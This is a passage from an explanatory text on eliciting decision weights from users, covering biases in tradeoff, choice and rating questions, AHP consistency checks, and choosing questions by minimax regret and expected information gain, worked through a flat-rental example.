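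The students first practised on simple questions. For example, they had to name the price that would make a trip with a 90% chance of good snow as valuable as a $300 trip with a 50% chance, and the computer then showed them the correct answer, $570. Each student then rated 18 trips, chose the best of three trips 18 times, and answered 18 tradeoff questions by adjusting the top criterion. The chart stayed on the screen throughout, but without numbers, so the students couldn't simply calculate the answers. The closer their answers were to the company's values, the more money they earned.

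In this first study, the company's value scales were straight lines. In a second study, 60 other MBA students worked with curved scales. For some criteria, the company cared mostly about avoiding the worst levels, and for others mostly about reaching the best. Huber and colleagues then worked out which values the students had in effect applied, and compared them with the chart:

| | Choices | Ratings | Tradeoff questions |
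|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the weight of the top criterion, straight scales | −7% | −9% | +46% |
| The same, curved scales | −9% | −21% | +23% |
| Error in the weight given to the worse half of each range, straight scales | +39% | +18% | +6% |
| The same, curved scales | +30% | +21% | −5% |
| Seconds per answer, straight scales | 19 | 11 | 26 |
| The same, curved scales | 48 | 20 | 53 |

Students answering tradeoff questions gave far too much weight to the criterion they were adjusting. Apart from this one serious flaw, tradeoff questions worked best. The students' answers reproduced the relative weights of the other criteria very well and closely followed the curves in the company's values. Huber and colleagues conclude that employees who put dollar values on two health benefits will probably undervalue both, but the ratio between the two values should be about right.

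The choices overemphasized bad levels. Huber and colleagues suggest that people may screen out options that are terrible in one respect, or may treat the middle of each range as normal and anything below it as a loss. With straight scales, the drop from the middle level to the worst should account for half of a criterion's weight, but in the choices it accounted for about 70%. The flat-hunter's choices could therefore imply a value of 0.7 for $1,700 when its real value to them is 0.5. If the same thing happened on all three criteria, Flat C, which avoids the worst rent and the worst commute, would score 0.60 instead of 0.475, close to Flat A's 0.64.

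Ratings were fast but imprecise. They also emphasized bad levels, though less strongly, and they barely reflected which way the company's values curved. Huber and colleagues recommend them for quickly expressing rough preferences.

The students' confidence poorly predicted these errors. In the first study, they were most confident in their choices and least confident in their answers to the tradeoff questions.

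The students had training, a chart and a reason to be accurate, which probably reduced their errors relative to those of ordinary users. But their tradeoff questions were also harder than those an assistant would normally ask, because the trips differed on four other criteria at once.

### Starting numbers

Several of these distortions may come from anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting number, such as the 10 in SMART or the 100 in swing weighting. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, observed that people move away from the starting number in roughly even steps. Adding 10 points to a score of 10 doubles it, while subtracting 10 points from 100 removes only a tenth. The same steps therefore produce weights that differ much more in SMART than in swing weighting.

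Rezaei and colleagues found this pattern among 146 university students in Tehran who weighted the criteria for choosing between the metro, a taxi and two kinds of bus. Among the 108 students who had the same most and least important criteria under both procedures, the most important of the four criteria had an average weight of 0.42 with SMART and 0.36 with swing weighting. The least important had an average weight of 0.07 with SMART and 0.13 with swing weighting.

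A tradeoff question has no starting score, but the person still has to start adjusting from some level. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) studied this with 336 people in six European countries. Participants considered apartments with rents from €600 to €1,500, commutes from 5 to 15 km, and shops between 100 and 500 metres away. In one version, they adjusted their most important criterion, usually rent, until the improvement was worth as much as a full swing in another criterion. In the other, they adjusted the more important criteria to match a full swing in the least important one.

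If people start at the worst level and stop too soon, they will say a small improvement in the adjusted criterion is worth a full swing in the other one. That makes the adjusted criterion look more valuable than it is. The results fit this explanation. When people adjusted the middle criterion instead of the most important one, the middle criterion's average weight rose from 0.27 to 0.33, and the most important criterion's weight fell from 0.59 to 0.55.

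Some participants' weights differed by more than these averages. For one participant, the weight of the middle criterion differed by 0.66 between the two versions. Sun and colleagues also used both sets of weights to rank simulated groups of five apartments. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.69, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Anchoring also affects value scales. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* reports that people gave biased answers when an analyst suggested a starting point for finding the midpoint of a scale, such as the rent halfway in value between $1,400 and $2,000. Leaving out the suggestion or adding an opposite one reduced the bias. An assistant that asks "Would you pay, say, $300 more for the shorter commute?" could bias the answer in the same way, so it is safer to ask for the amount without suggesting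 one.

### The criterion used as the answer scale

People tend to overweight a criterion when they have to answer in its units, an effect psychologists call scale compatibility. Someone who answers in dollars is already thinking about the rent and may find it easier to use than minutes or square metres. Anchoring may also contribute, because the obvious starting point is equal rent for the two flats, and people may not move far enough from it.

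This would explain why price was so important under pricing out in the nuclear waste experiment. According to Huber and colleagues, the other three procedures did not always use money as the yardstick and did not produce the same jump. In Huber's own experiments, the criterion the students adjusted was also the most important one, so the two influences are hard to separate completely. But the most important criterion gained no weight when the same students made choices or ratings, which points to the answer scale as the cause.

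Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen found no such effect. Their participants also adjusted the more important criterion, but the ratios were close to those from swing weighting. Many of the criteria, such as job security, had no natural units, so participants may have treated the tradeoff questions as another scoring task. The size of the effect on a flat-hunter's answers is therefore uncertain.

Even a moderate effect could change the recommendation. In the first of Huber's studies, the weight of the top criterion rose from 36% to about 53%, so everything else, measured in units of that criterion, was worth about half what it should have been. In the second study, everything else was worth about 29% less than it should have been. According to the flat-hunter's answers, Flat B's advantages over Flat A are worth $480 a month but cost $600. If the answers understate that value by more than 20%, Flat B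 is the better choice.

An assistant can look for this bias by asking the question in both directions. Suppose the user's true rate is $9 a minute, but they always stop at five sixths of the right adjustment. They would say that saving 40 minutes is worth $300 more in rent, instead of $360, which implies $7.50 a minute. In the other direction, they would say that $300 more in rent requires a commute about 28 minutes shorter, instead of 33, which implies $10.80 a minute. The true rate lies between the two implied rates. If the shortfall is the same fraction in both directions, the square root of their product is exactly $9.

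### Weights that are too equal

Equalizing is the tendency to give all criteria similar weights. Huber's students did this in their choices and ratings. They correctly treated the top three criteria as the most important but didn't distinguish enough between them. A 10-point difference between two of the company's weights shrank to about 6.8 points in the first study and 5.7 in the second. Huber and colleagues think people save effort by considering several criteria but ignoring how much the criteria differ in importance. In their simulations, random error alone could not reproduce the pattern.

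If the flat-hunter's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 moved towards equality as much as in the first study, they would become 0.45, 0.31 and 0.24, and Flat A would stay narrowly ahead of Flat B. If they moved as much as in the second study, they would become 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26, and Flat B would win. Moving the weights towards equality therefore favours Flat B, while answering in dollars favours Flat A.

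SMART and swing weighting also seem to flatten weights. In an earlier experiment by Rezaei, people used both procedures to estimate quantities whose true sizes he knew. With both procedures, they overestimated the small quantities and underestimated the large ones. Anchoring can flatten weights whether the starting number is 10 or 100, because it keeps every score too close to that number.

Rezaei and colleagues argue that the best-worst method is less biased because its weights are more spread out. In the Tehran experiment, it gave the most important criterion an average weight of 0.56, compared with 0.43 for SMART and 0.37 for swing weighting in the same group. But nobody knew the students' true weights, so the best-worst weights could be too spread out. At least part of the extra spread could come from the method's scale of 1 to 9, which also produced widely spread weights when Pöyhönen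 and Hämäläinen's participants used it in the analytic hierarchy process.

### Choosing by the most important criterion

Choice questions may have the opposite problem. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic 1988, reprinted 2012) described what psychologists now call the prominence effect. People more often favour the option that is better on the most important criterion when they choose between options than when they answer tradeoff questions about them.

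Suppose a user says that Flat B would be as good as Flat A if Flat B cost $1,880. If the landlord then offers Flat B at that price, the user should find the choice difficult. But if rent is the most important criterion, the user will tend to choose Flat A because it is cheaper, which is called the prominence effect.

Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found the same difference between other kinds of question. The most important criterion had more influence when people chose an option or said how strongly they preferred it than when they filled in a missing level or gave a money value. Its influence on ratings fell in between. They explain this by proposing that people match their strategy to the task. People making a choice only have to decide which option is better, which they can do by looking at the most important criterion,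 while people filling in an amount have to think about amounts.

Huber's students did not show this effect, and if anything gave the top criterion slightly too little weight in their choices. Huber and colleagues point out that they used five criteria, whereas most studies of prominence use two. Their students also worked from a chart of someone else's values instead of having to work out their own. An assistant's choice questions will often vary just two criteria and always concern the user's own values, so they resemble the experiments that did find the effect. An assistant that infers weights from such choices should suspect it is overestimating the weight of the most important criterion.

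### Splitting a criterion

Dividing a criterion into parts usually increases its total weight. Suppose a user scores rent 100, commute 60 and floor area 40 in swing weighting, and the assistant then replaces floor area with bedroom size and living room size. To be consistent, the user should give the two parts 40 points between them, but someone who works down the list in round numbers might give them 40 and 30. Floor area then has 70 points instead of 40, the price of a square metre rises from $8 to $14, and Flat A's advantage over Flat B shrinks from $120 a month to $30.

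In an experiment Pöyhönen describes, one branch of a set of criteria had an average weight of 0.47 when people weighted it as a whole and 0.64 when they weighted its four parts separately. But one participant gave the same branch 0.77 as a whole and 0.79 in parts, and for some people splitting a criterion reduced its weight. Pöyhönen's explanation is that people use numbers to express an order, and because the weights must then sum to 1, each extra criterion takes weight from the others.

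With surrogate weights, splitting a criterion can change its total weight even when the user makes no mistakes. Under rank order centroid weights, floor area gets 0.111 when it ranks last of three criteria. If it is split into two parts that rank third and fourth of four, they get 0.146 and 0.063. Together that is 0.208, almost double the original weight, although the user's preferences are the same.

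This matters when an assistant builds its list of criteria from a conversation. A user who talks at length about the kitchen, the storage space and the balcony may end up with several criteria for the flat and only one for the commute. The assistant can reduce the problem by grouping related criteria and asking about the group, for example "How much more rent would you pay for all of these together?"

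### Biased measurement or constructed preference

Researchers interpret the weights' dependence on the procedure in two ways. On one view, a person has a true weight for the commute, and each procedure measures it with some bias. On the other, the person often has no such number in mind and constructs a preference while answering, using whatever the question makes easy to think about. The psychologist Paul Slovic developed the second view, as did John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson. Tversky thought the effect of the elicitation method on people's choices was perhaps the main evidence for it.

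Weber and Johnson argue in *Constructing Preferences from Memory* that people answer questions about their preferences by searching their memory for relevant experiences, so preferences are neither fixed nor made up from nothing each time. What comes to mind depends on the question. People think first about what is good in each option when they have to pick one, and about what is bad when they have to reject one.

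Small cues can have the same effect. In one experiment that Weber and Johnson describe, an online furniture shop showed some visitors a background of clouds. These visitors were more likely to choose a comfortable, expensive couch over a cheaper, less comfortable one. Asking people about their intentions can also change what they do later. In another study, people who answered a single question about whether they intended to buy a computer were about a third more likely to buy one in the following months.

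The fact that people's weights change with the procedure does not alone prove that they lack true weights. Huber's students could see the company's values on the screen, so they had nothing to construct, yet they still gave different weights depending on the format. Scale compatibility and equalizing can therefore arise when people are only expressing values they already have. Prominence is more likely to be an effect of construction, because it appears when people use their own values and did not appear among these students, although the two cases also differed in the number of criteria.

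Each view may be right for some users. Someone who has commuted an hour a day for years probably has a fairly settled idea of what a shorter journey is worth, while someone moving to an unfamiliar city may be working it out for the first time.

If there is a true weight, the assistant should choose the least biased question and correct for any remaining error. A fixed correction would be risky, though, because the overweighting of the adjusted criterion was 46% in one of Huber's studies and 23% in the other, despite similar procedures. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen found no sign of it.

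If the user is constructing the preference, the assistant's questions help shape it, and there is no hidden number to recover. A fair process then matters more. The assistant should mention both what the user would gain and what they would give up, avoid suggesting an amount, and let the user revise an answer after seeing what it implies. Some answers can still be worse than others. For example, a user who values a minute at $7.50 in one format and $13.50 in another can't act on both figures when choosing between Flats A and B.

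### Whether to average the answers

Averaging the weights from several procedures is justified if their errors are random, because random errors partly cancel out. It also helps if the procedures err in opposite directions, as when a user answers once in dollars and once in minutes. Sun and colleagues recommend a similar combination, in which the person adjusts the most important criterion in some questions and matches the least important one in others. They then fit a single set of weights to all the answers. In their experiment, the combined weight of the most important criterion was 0.58, between the 0.59 and 0.55 from the separate versions. A fit to both sets of answers would be expected to fall between the two, so the result doesn't show that 0.58 is closer to the truth.

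Averaging doesn't help when the errors are in the same direction. If SMART and swing weighting both make weights too equal, their average will be too equal as well. If the user is constructing a preference, the average may represent a view they never held. Pöyhönen makes a similar objection to averaging across people, which in the worst case produces weights that describe nobody.

An average can also hide a disagreement that the user ought to know about. For the participant at the start of this section, the SMART and swing weights average 0.48, 0.32 and 0.21. These averages put Flat A ahead by 0.58 to 0.52, even though one of the two procedures put Flat B ahead. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen do recommend using more than one procedure, but their purpose is to find inconsistencies and understand what people mean by their numbers.

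The assistant can do better by using each format for what it does well. The user's money values of $360 for the shorter commute and $240 for the extra space may both be too low, but Huber's results suggest that their ratio of 3 to 2 is fairly reliable. The assistant can then ask the user to choose between Flat A and Flat B. If the user prefers Flat B, its advantages must be worth at least $600 to them rather than the $480 their stated values imply, so the assistant should raise both values by at least a quarter. This choice has its own biases, such as an aversion to bad levels, but that aversion should at least count against both flats, because Flat A is worst on commute and Flat B is worst on rent.

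## Checking the answers for consistency

Swing scores of 100, 60 and 40 can't contradict one another, because any three positive numbers give a valid set of weights. An assistant that asks nothing more can't tell whether the user meant them. To find out, it has to ask a question whose answer the scores already imply. It can ask more questions of the same kind, switch to another format, or have the user choose between whole flats.

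### Circular answers

The simplest check is for transitivity. A user who prefers Flat A to Flat B, and Flat B to Flat C, should also prefer Flat A to Flat C. If the user picks Flat C over Flat A, the choices form a circle, and no set of weights can reproduce all three.

This check needs overlapping questions, which software such as PAPRIKA skips to save time.

A single circle among close options means little. In the logistic model with k = 10, a user whose weights never change still produces a circle about 18% of the time when choosing between each pair of the three flats. Someone choosing at random produces one 25% of the time, so the check barely distinguishes the two users. With k = 50, the steady user's rate falls to 0.3% and a circle would be a real warning, but the assistant doesn't know k at the start.

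### The consistency ratio

In the analytic hierarchy process, users say how many times as important one criterion is as another, so their answers can be inconsistent even when the ranking isn't circular. Suppose a user says that rent is twice as important as commute, commute is twice as important as floor area, and rent is twice as important as floor area. The ranking is consistent, but the first two answers imply that rent is four times as important as floor area.

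| | Rent | Commute | Floor area | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.4934 |
| Commute | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 0.3108 |
| Floor area | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.1958 |

Multiplying the first row by the weights gives 0.4934 + 2 × 0.3108 + 2 × 0.1958 = 1.5066, which is about 3.054 times rent's own weight. The consistency index measures how far this factor, the principal eigenvalue λmax, exceeds the number of criteria, n:

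CI = (λmax − n) / (n − 1) = 0.054 / 2 = 0.027

The consistency ratio is the table's consistency index divided by the average index of tables filled in at random, which is about 0.58 for three criteria. Here the ratio is 0.027 / 0.58, or about 0.05. By Saaty's rule of thumb, a person should reconsider their answers if the ratio is above 0.1, so this table passes.

The limit is loose. With the first two answers fixed at 2, the third could be any whole number from 2 to 9 and the table would still pass, although the implied prices differ a great deal:

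| Rent to commute, commute to area, rent to area | Consistency ratio | Price of a minute | Price of a square metre | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.05 | $9.45 | $7.94 | Flat A |
| 2, 2, 4 | 0 | $7.50 | $5.00 | Flat A |
| 2, 2, 9 | 0.06 | $5.72 | $2.91 | Flat A |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | $15.00 | $20.00 | Flat B |

The user's true rates are $9 and $8, so the slightly inconsistent answers in the top row are the most accurate. They are reasonable roundings of the true ratios, 1.67, 1.5 and 2.5. Changing the third answer to 4 would make the answers perfectly consistent but the weights less accurate. A bored user who rates everything as equally important also gives perfectly consistent answers, but they lead the system to recommend the wrong flat.

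The ratio also doesn't replace the check on order. If the user answers in decimals and says that rent is 1.2 times as important as commute, commute 1.2 times as important as floor area, and floor area 1.2 times as important as rent, the answers are circular, but their ratio is only 0.03.

### Whether a failed check matters

Real people's answers often fail the 0.1 limit. In *Are multi-criteria decision-making tools useful?*, Ishizaka and Siraj (2018) had 145 people at a British university, mostly students, rank five campus coffee shops. Each person then used software for either the analytic hierarchy process, SMART, or MACBETH. In MACBETH, users make pairwise judgments in words, and the software calculates no weights until those judgments are consistent. After seeing the computed ranking, participants ranked the shops again.

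Participants had a reason to take care, because their answers could affect which shop their £10 voucher was for. The voucher was for the highest-ranked of three shops drawn at random, and a coin toss decided whether to use the participant's own first ranking or the computed one. A participant who disliked the result could offer up to £1 to swap the voucher for one that matched their final ranking.

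About half of the final rankings were closer to the computed ranking than to the participant's first ranking, and about a quarter were closer to the first. Of the 45 people who reported a consistency ratio for the analytic hierarchy process, only 8 had a ratio below 0.1. Inconsistency had no significant effect on how often the tool helped, whether the researchers set the threshold at 0.1 or as high as 0.3. They concluded that the usual limit of 0.1 could be relaxed.

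That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The comparison at 0.1 included only three consistent people. The tool helped two of them and 20 of the 31 inconsistent people. With a group that small, only a very large difference would have shown up. "Helped" was also defined generously, to include cases where the final ranking was equally far from the other two rankings.

In *Does AHP help us make a choice?*, Ishizaka, Balkenborg and Kaplan (2010) also measured consistency by how much people's own rankings changed during the session. They gave 21 students £15 each to buy one of five boxes of chocolates. Only 31% had a consistency ratio of 0.1 or below, and the ratio was unrelated to how much a student's rankings changed. The rankings changed most for two students who had refused to taste the chocolates and one who had trouble telling them apart. In this small group, asking for the ranking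 again identified people who were unsure of what they wanted better than the consistency ratio did.

### Asking for the same value in another format

The user's swing scores imply that the shorter commute is worth $360 a month. The assistant can test this by asking directly how much more rent the user would pay for it. If the user says $240, a minute is worth $6 instead of $9, a small gap compared with those Borcherding and colleagues found between formats.

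Both answers are below the $480 threshold, so the assistant should recommend Flat A either way.

The true value may well lie between the two answers, since the biases described in the previous section would make the dollar answer too low and the swing scores too high. But if the dollar answer is only half the true value, as the first of Huber's studies would suggest, the shorter commute is worth $480, which is right on the threshold.

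An answer of $600 would reverse the recommendation and make Flat B better by $120 a month. The assistant would then have one answer $120 below the threshold and another $120 above it, and choosing the wrong flat would cost the user $120 a month either way. Neither flat is a safe default, so the assistant has to ask the user again.

### Comparing the result with the user's own favourite

The assistant can also show the user all three flats and ask which one they would take. It should do this before revealing that Flat A ranks first under the user's weights, because a user who has seen the recommendation may just repeat it.

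Suppose the user picks Flat B. By the user's stated rates, Flat A is better by $120 a month. There are several possible reasons for the mismatch:

- The user undervalued the commute or the space when answering the earlier questions.
- Flat B has something that isn't on the list, such as a balcony, that is worth at least $120 a month to the user.
- An hour's commute is close to a limit the user hasn't mentioned, so the straight-line scale understates how bad it is.
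- The user chose at a glance and overlooked the rent.

The assistant can start by asking why the user chose Flat B. If the answer is the balcony, it can ask whether the user would still choose Flat B if Flat A had one too. If the user would switch to Flat A, the list of criteria needs changing, and raising the weight on commute would have been a mistake.

Such mismatches can be common when the subject is unfamiliar. In *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel (1990) asked members of the West German public to judge long-term energy policies, first intuitively and then with a multiattribute model. The two sets of judgments often conflicted, and participants were eager to resolve the differences. According to Ishizaka and colleagues' review of the study, 80% changed their initial ranking and 67% changed their favourite policy, mostly toward the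 model's results.

The model matched the person's own judgement much more often when the options were chocolates. In the experiment by Ishizaka and colleagues, 12 of the 19 students who had tasted the chocolates put the same box first in all three of their own rankings, and the computed ranking also put that box first for 11 of those 12. So the method usually found a clear favourite, even though most students had failed the consistency limit. This was a fairly easy test, though, because taste's average weight was more than twice that of any other criterion. With only three flats, a match is even weaker evidence, because a random recommendation would match the user's favourite a third of the time.

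### What to do with a conflict

The assistant should show the user both answers and what they imply. For example, it could say, "Your scores imply that the shorter commute is worth about $360 a month to you, but when I asked directly, you said $240. Would you change either one?" If the user settles on $300, a minute is worth $7.50.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested a similarly neutral procedure with 110 people, mostly students. Participants first said which of several rules, including transitivity, they would allow to make choices for them. They then chose between lotteries. Although 83% adopted transitivity, 43% of those people then broke it. They then saw the rule beside the choices that broke it, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Across all six rules, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of conflicts, dropped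 the rule in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%.

If the user doesn't want to settle a conflict, the assistant can still continue by keeping both answers as a range, here $240 to $360 for the shorter commute, and scoring every flat at both ends. Flat A comes first at both, so the assistant can recommend it without knowing which answer is right. If the answers were $360 and $600, the assistant could tell the user that Flat A is better if the shorter commute is worth less than $480 to them, and Flat B if it is worth more. *Preference Programming*, a review of methods that work with incomplete preference information, argues that these methods may do better than conventional analysis when questions take a lot of time or effort.

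Having software repair inconsistent answers is less promising. In *Are inconsistent decisions better?* (Linares, 2009), 18 graduate students compared cars in pairs, and an algorithm then removed circular preferences from their answers. Most of the students said the repaired answers did not represent their preferences any better.

Software can even produce a passing consistency ratio without a user. In *Doc2AHP* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), language models fill in the pairwise comparisons from documents, and an optimisation program adjusts them until the ratio is below 0.1. Every table passed, even with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. With that model, only 71% of tables passed under a simpler method, and none passed when several copies of the model debated the answers.

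A low ratio did not guarantee an accurate ranking. When Wu and colleagues used the larger model GPT-5.2 to recommend family hotels, the debate method had the lowest average ratio of the three methods but ranked the best hotels least accurately. The repair step did seem to help a little, since removing it lowered the accuracy score from 0.993 to 0.977, where 1 is perfect. Repair may be useful for correcting a model's random errors. But the researchers could measure accuracy against existing quality ratings, and an assistant has no such ratings for how much one user dislikes commuting.

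### Revising or deferring

A user might raise $240 to $360 because the comparison made them think again, or because a calculated number looks authoritative. The chocolate experiment suggests that seeing a calculated result moves people towards it more than answering the questions does. After the students had entered all their comparisons, but before they saw the computed ranking, two moved their own rankings towards it and two moved away. Once they had seen it, six moved towards it and none moved away.

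Some students explained that the result had reminded them to give certain criteria more weight, which is a good reason to revise. Others may just have followed the computer. Ishizaka and Siraj suggest testing this directly by giving people random rankings presented as real ones. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Huizingh and Vrolijk, which Ishizaka and colleagues describe. Its 180 participants chose a room to rent and were more satisfied with the result of the analytic hierarchy process than with a random selection. So people probably don't accept just any answer, although being satisfied with a result is different from changing one's mind because of it.

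As a control similar to a placebo, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered participants the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". About one in ten participants adopted each opposite rule. When their choices broke an opposite rule they had adopted, they changed the choices to fit it in 25 of 124 conflicts, or 20%. That is well below the 47% for the sensible rules, but it suggests that some revisions are mere compliance.

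The difference also depends on the rule. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and found that people changed their choices to fit the rule significantly more often than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules. These were transitivity and the rule that removing an option you didn't choose shouldn't change your choice. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second rule, with a smaller effect. For a more complicated rule about mixing lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had studied online, people changed their choices to fit the rule and its opposite equally often, in 31% of cases.

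This is fairly encouraging for an assistant that points out a circle in the user's answers, because people seem to recognise a circle as a mistake. A gap between $240 and $360 is harder to judge, since the user has to follow a calculation to see that the answers conflict. The assistant can lower the risk that the user simply defers to it by presenting both figures as the user's own and making it as easy to keep the $240 as to change it.

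### Consistent answers that are still wrong

MACBETH guarantees consistency, but the weights can still depend heavily on the method. In the coffee-shop experiment, people who used MACBETH gave a good location an average weight of 39%. The average was 19% with the analytic hierarchy process and 20% with SMART, although the three groups of participants were similar.

People who ignore the range can also be perfectly consistent. Suppose the landlord cuts Flat B's rent to $1,700, but the user overlooks the change and repeats the ratios of 1.67, 1.5 and 2.5. The consistency ratio is 0, but the answers now lead to the wrong flat.

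Asking the user for a dollar value can expose an inconsistency that more pairwise questions would miss, because their answers would agree with one another. Here the weights imply that the shorter commute is worth $180 a month, but the user, asked directly, says $360.

People can ignore the size of a change when they answer in dollars too, as the study of car safety devices found. To test for this, the assistant can split the change in two and ask what it is worth to cut the commute from 60 minutes to 40, and then from 40 to 20. The two dollar values should add up to the value of the whole change, even if the user minds long commutes more than short ones. A user who says $360 for each half and $360 for the whole is valuing "a shorter commute" regardless of how many minutes it saves.

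## Choosing the next question and knowing when to stop

Every check in the previous section adds a question for the user to answer. A person choosing a home will probably tolerate several, but a bored user may start answering carelessly or leave. An assistant therefore needs a way to pick the most useful questions and to notice when another one would no longer help.

### How much effort each method takes

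Németh and colleagues rated methods for weighting criteria in healthcare by the resources they need and their chance of bias:

| Method | Resources needed | Chance of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Direct weighting | Low | High |
| SMART combined with swing weighting | Low | Moderate to high |
| Analytic hierarchy process | Moderate | Moderate |
| MACBETH | Moderate | Moderate to low |
| Discrete choice experiments, PAPRIKA, conjoint analysis | High | Low |

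They concluded that the more complex methods are less prone to bias but require more resources from everyone involved. This is their own judgment, drawn from the literature and personal experience, so it is weak evidence. The resources also include research budgets and experts' time, which hardly matter for an assistant once someone has written the software. The low bias rating for choice surveys is also hard to reconcile with Huber's experiments, in which people put far too much emphasis on bad levels when choosing.

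Two trials with patients give better evidence about effort. In *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023) had 459 Dutch adults with diabetes evaluate devices for monitoring blood sugar. Each person did a swing weighting exercise with seven criteria and a discrete choice experiment with 12 choices, in random order. They rated the choices 4.6 for ease of answering and swing weighting 3.9, on a scale from 1 (most difficult) to 6 (easiest). More people also dropped out during swing weighting (165) than during the choices (101). The whole survey took about 19 minutes on average, but the researchers did not report times for each method.

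In the other trial, swing weighting was no harder than the discrete choice experiment. *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance* (Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied 307 people with lung cancer in Italy and Belgium. About two thirds to three quarters found each task easy or very easy. They had only five criteria to consider and watched videos explaining the tasks, which may have helped. The analysis included only people who finished both tasks, so it can't show which task caused more people to drop out.

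The two methods also produced very different weights. Among lung cancer patients, the chance of surviving five years had about 60% of the total weight in the choices, but only about a third in swing weighting. Among people with diabetes, the most important criterion had 14.9 times the weight of the least important in the choices, but only 1.4 times in swing weighting. Whichello and colleagues suspected that swing weighting itself produces flat weights, because they got a similar result when they ignored the points and used rank order centroid weights.

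However, that check suggests instead that people ranked the criteria in very different orders. With seven criteria, the centroid formula always gives the top criterion about 18 times the weight of the bottom one, so if the average weights are nearly equal, the rankings must have varied widely. Some people may have been confused, but others may have wanted different things. An assistant works with one person at a time, so flat averages across people are less of a warning than they first appear.

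These trials slightly favour choice questions for an assistant, at least when there are many criteria and nobody to explain the task. But the choice survey estimated its weights from more than 5,000 answers. An assistant might get five or six from its one user, so it has to choose its questions much more carefully.

### Recommending with incomplete weights

The $480 threshold was one case where a rough answer was enough. More generally, an assistant can keep every set of weights that fits the answers so far and check whether one flat ranks first under all of them.

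Németh and colleagues cite a version of SMART and swing weighting that accepts imprecise answers. Suppose the user gives the rent swing 100 points, the commute swing "somewhere between 50 and 70" and the area swing "between 30 and 50". The rent swing is $600, so the shorter commute is worth $300 to $420 a month and the extra space $180 to $300. Even at the top of both ranges, Flat B's advantages over Flat A are worth $420 + $150 = $570, but they cost $600. Flat C does best against Flat A when the commute is worth $420 and the space $180, and even then it is $75 worse. Flat A is the best choice for any values in these ranges, so the assistant can stop asking.

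Usually the first answers leave more than one possible winner. Suppose the user has only ranked the swings: rent, then commute, then floor area. The shorter commute could be worth anything from $0 to $600, and the extra space anything from $0 up to the value of the commute. The assistant can then work out how much the user might lose by taking each flat. The losses change in straight lines with the two values, so the largest loss always occurs at a corner of the permitted region, and there are only three corners to check:

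| Value of commute swing | Value of area swing | Loss from Flat A | Loss from Flat B | Loss from Flat C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $600 | $300 |
| $600 | $0 | $150 | $150 | $0 |
| $600 | $600 | $300 | $0 | $450 |
| Largest loss | | **$300** | $600 | $450 |

These losses are the user's regret, and the largest figure for each flat is its maximum regret. Under the minimax regret rule, the assistant recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret, here Flat A. But the user could still be losing $300 a month, so the assistant should ask another question.

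The assistant can compare possible questions by the maximum regret that each answer would leave. One possible question is "Would you pay $450 more a month to cut the commute from 60 minutes to 20?" If the user says no, Flat A's maximum regret falls to $75. If the user says yes, Flat B becomes the safest choice, with a maximum regret of about $188. The user in the example values the shorter commute at $360, so they say no. If the assistant then asks whether 70 m² instead of 40 m² is worth $300 a month, the user says no again, and the maximum regret falls to $37.50. Only Flat C could now be better than Flat A, and only if the user cares very little about space.

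The assistant could reasonably stop asking questions at this point. It has asked for one ranking and two yes-or-no answers, and the recommendation costs the user at most $37.50 a month.

Minimax regret needs no assumptions about which weights are likely, but this makes it very cautious. The $300 figure after the ranking is for a user who values all three swings equally, and someone who ranked them easily probably doesn't. The method also treats every answer as certain. If the user misreads the question and says no to $450, the assistant rules out their real weights and never reconsiders them.

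### Learning from answers that may be wrong

Bayesian methods allow for mistakes by making some weights less probable instead of ruling them out. To illustrate the procedure's four steps, suppose the assistant considers only two sets of weights for rent, commute and floor area: (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Flat A scores 0.6 and Flat B scores 0.5 under the first set, and the scores are reversed under the second. The assistant is deciding whether to ask "Flat A or Flat B?"

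1. **Prior.** The assistant decides how probable each set is before asking. Here each has a probability of 0.5.
2. **Likelihood.** It works out how probable each answer would be if a given set were correct, using the logistic model from earlier. Here T stands for the noise in the user's answers and equals 1/k. With T = 0.1, the user picks Flat A 73% of the time under the first set and 27% of the time under the second.
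3. **Update.** If the user answers "Flat A", the assistant multiplies each prior by the likelihood of that answer and rescales the results to sum to 1. The probability of the first set becomes (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73.
4. **Expected information gain.** Before choosing a question, the assistant calculates how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty on average, and it asks the question with the largest reduction.

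Statisticians measure uncertainty as entropy. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability p, the entropy in bits is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain from a question is the answer's current entropy minus the average entropy that would remain if the assistant knew the weights. The assistant can't predict the answer to "Flat A or Flat B?" at all, so the answer's current entropy is 1 bit. Even if the assistant knew the weights, noise in the user's answers would leave H(0.73) = 0.84 bits, so the expected gain is 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 bits.

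The same calculation ranks other questions the assistant could ask:

| Question | Score difference, first set | Score difference, second set | Expected gain (T = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A or Flat B? | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.16 bits |
| $1,400 and 60 min, or $2,000 and 20 min, same size? | 0.20 | 0 | 0.13 bits |
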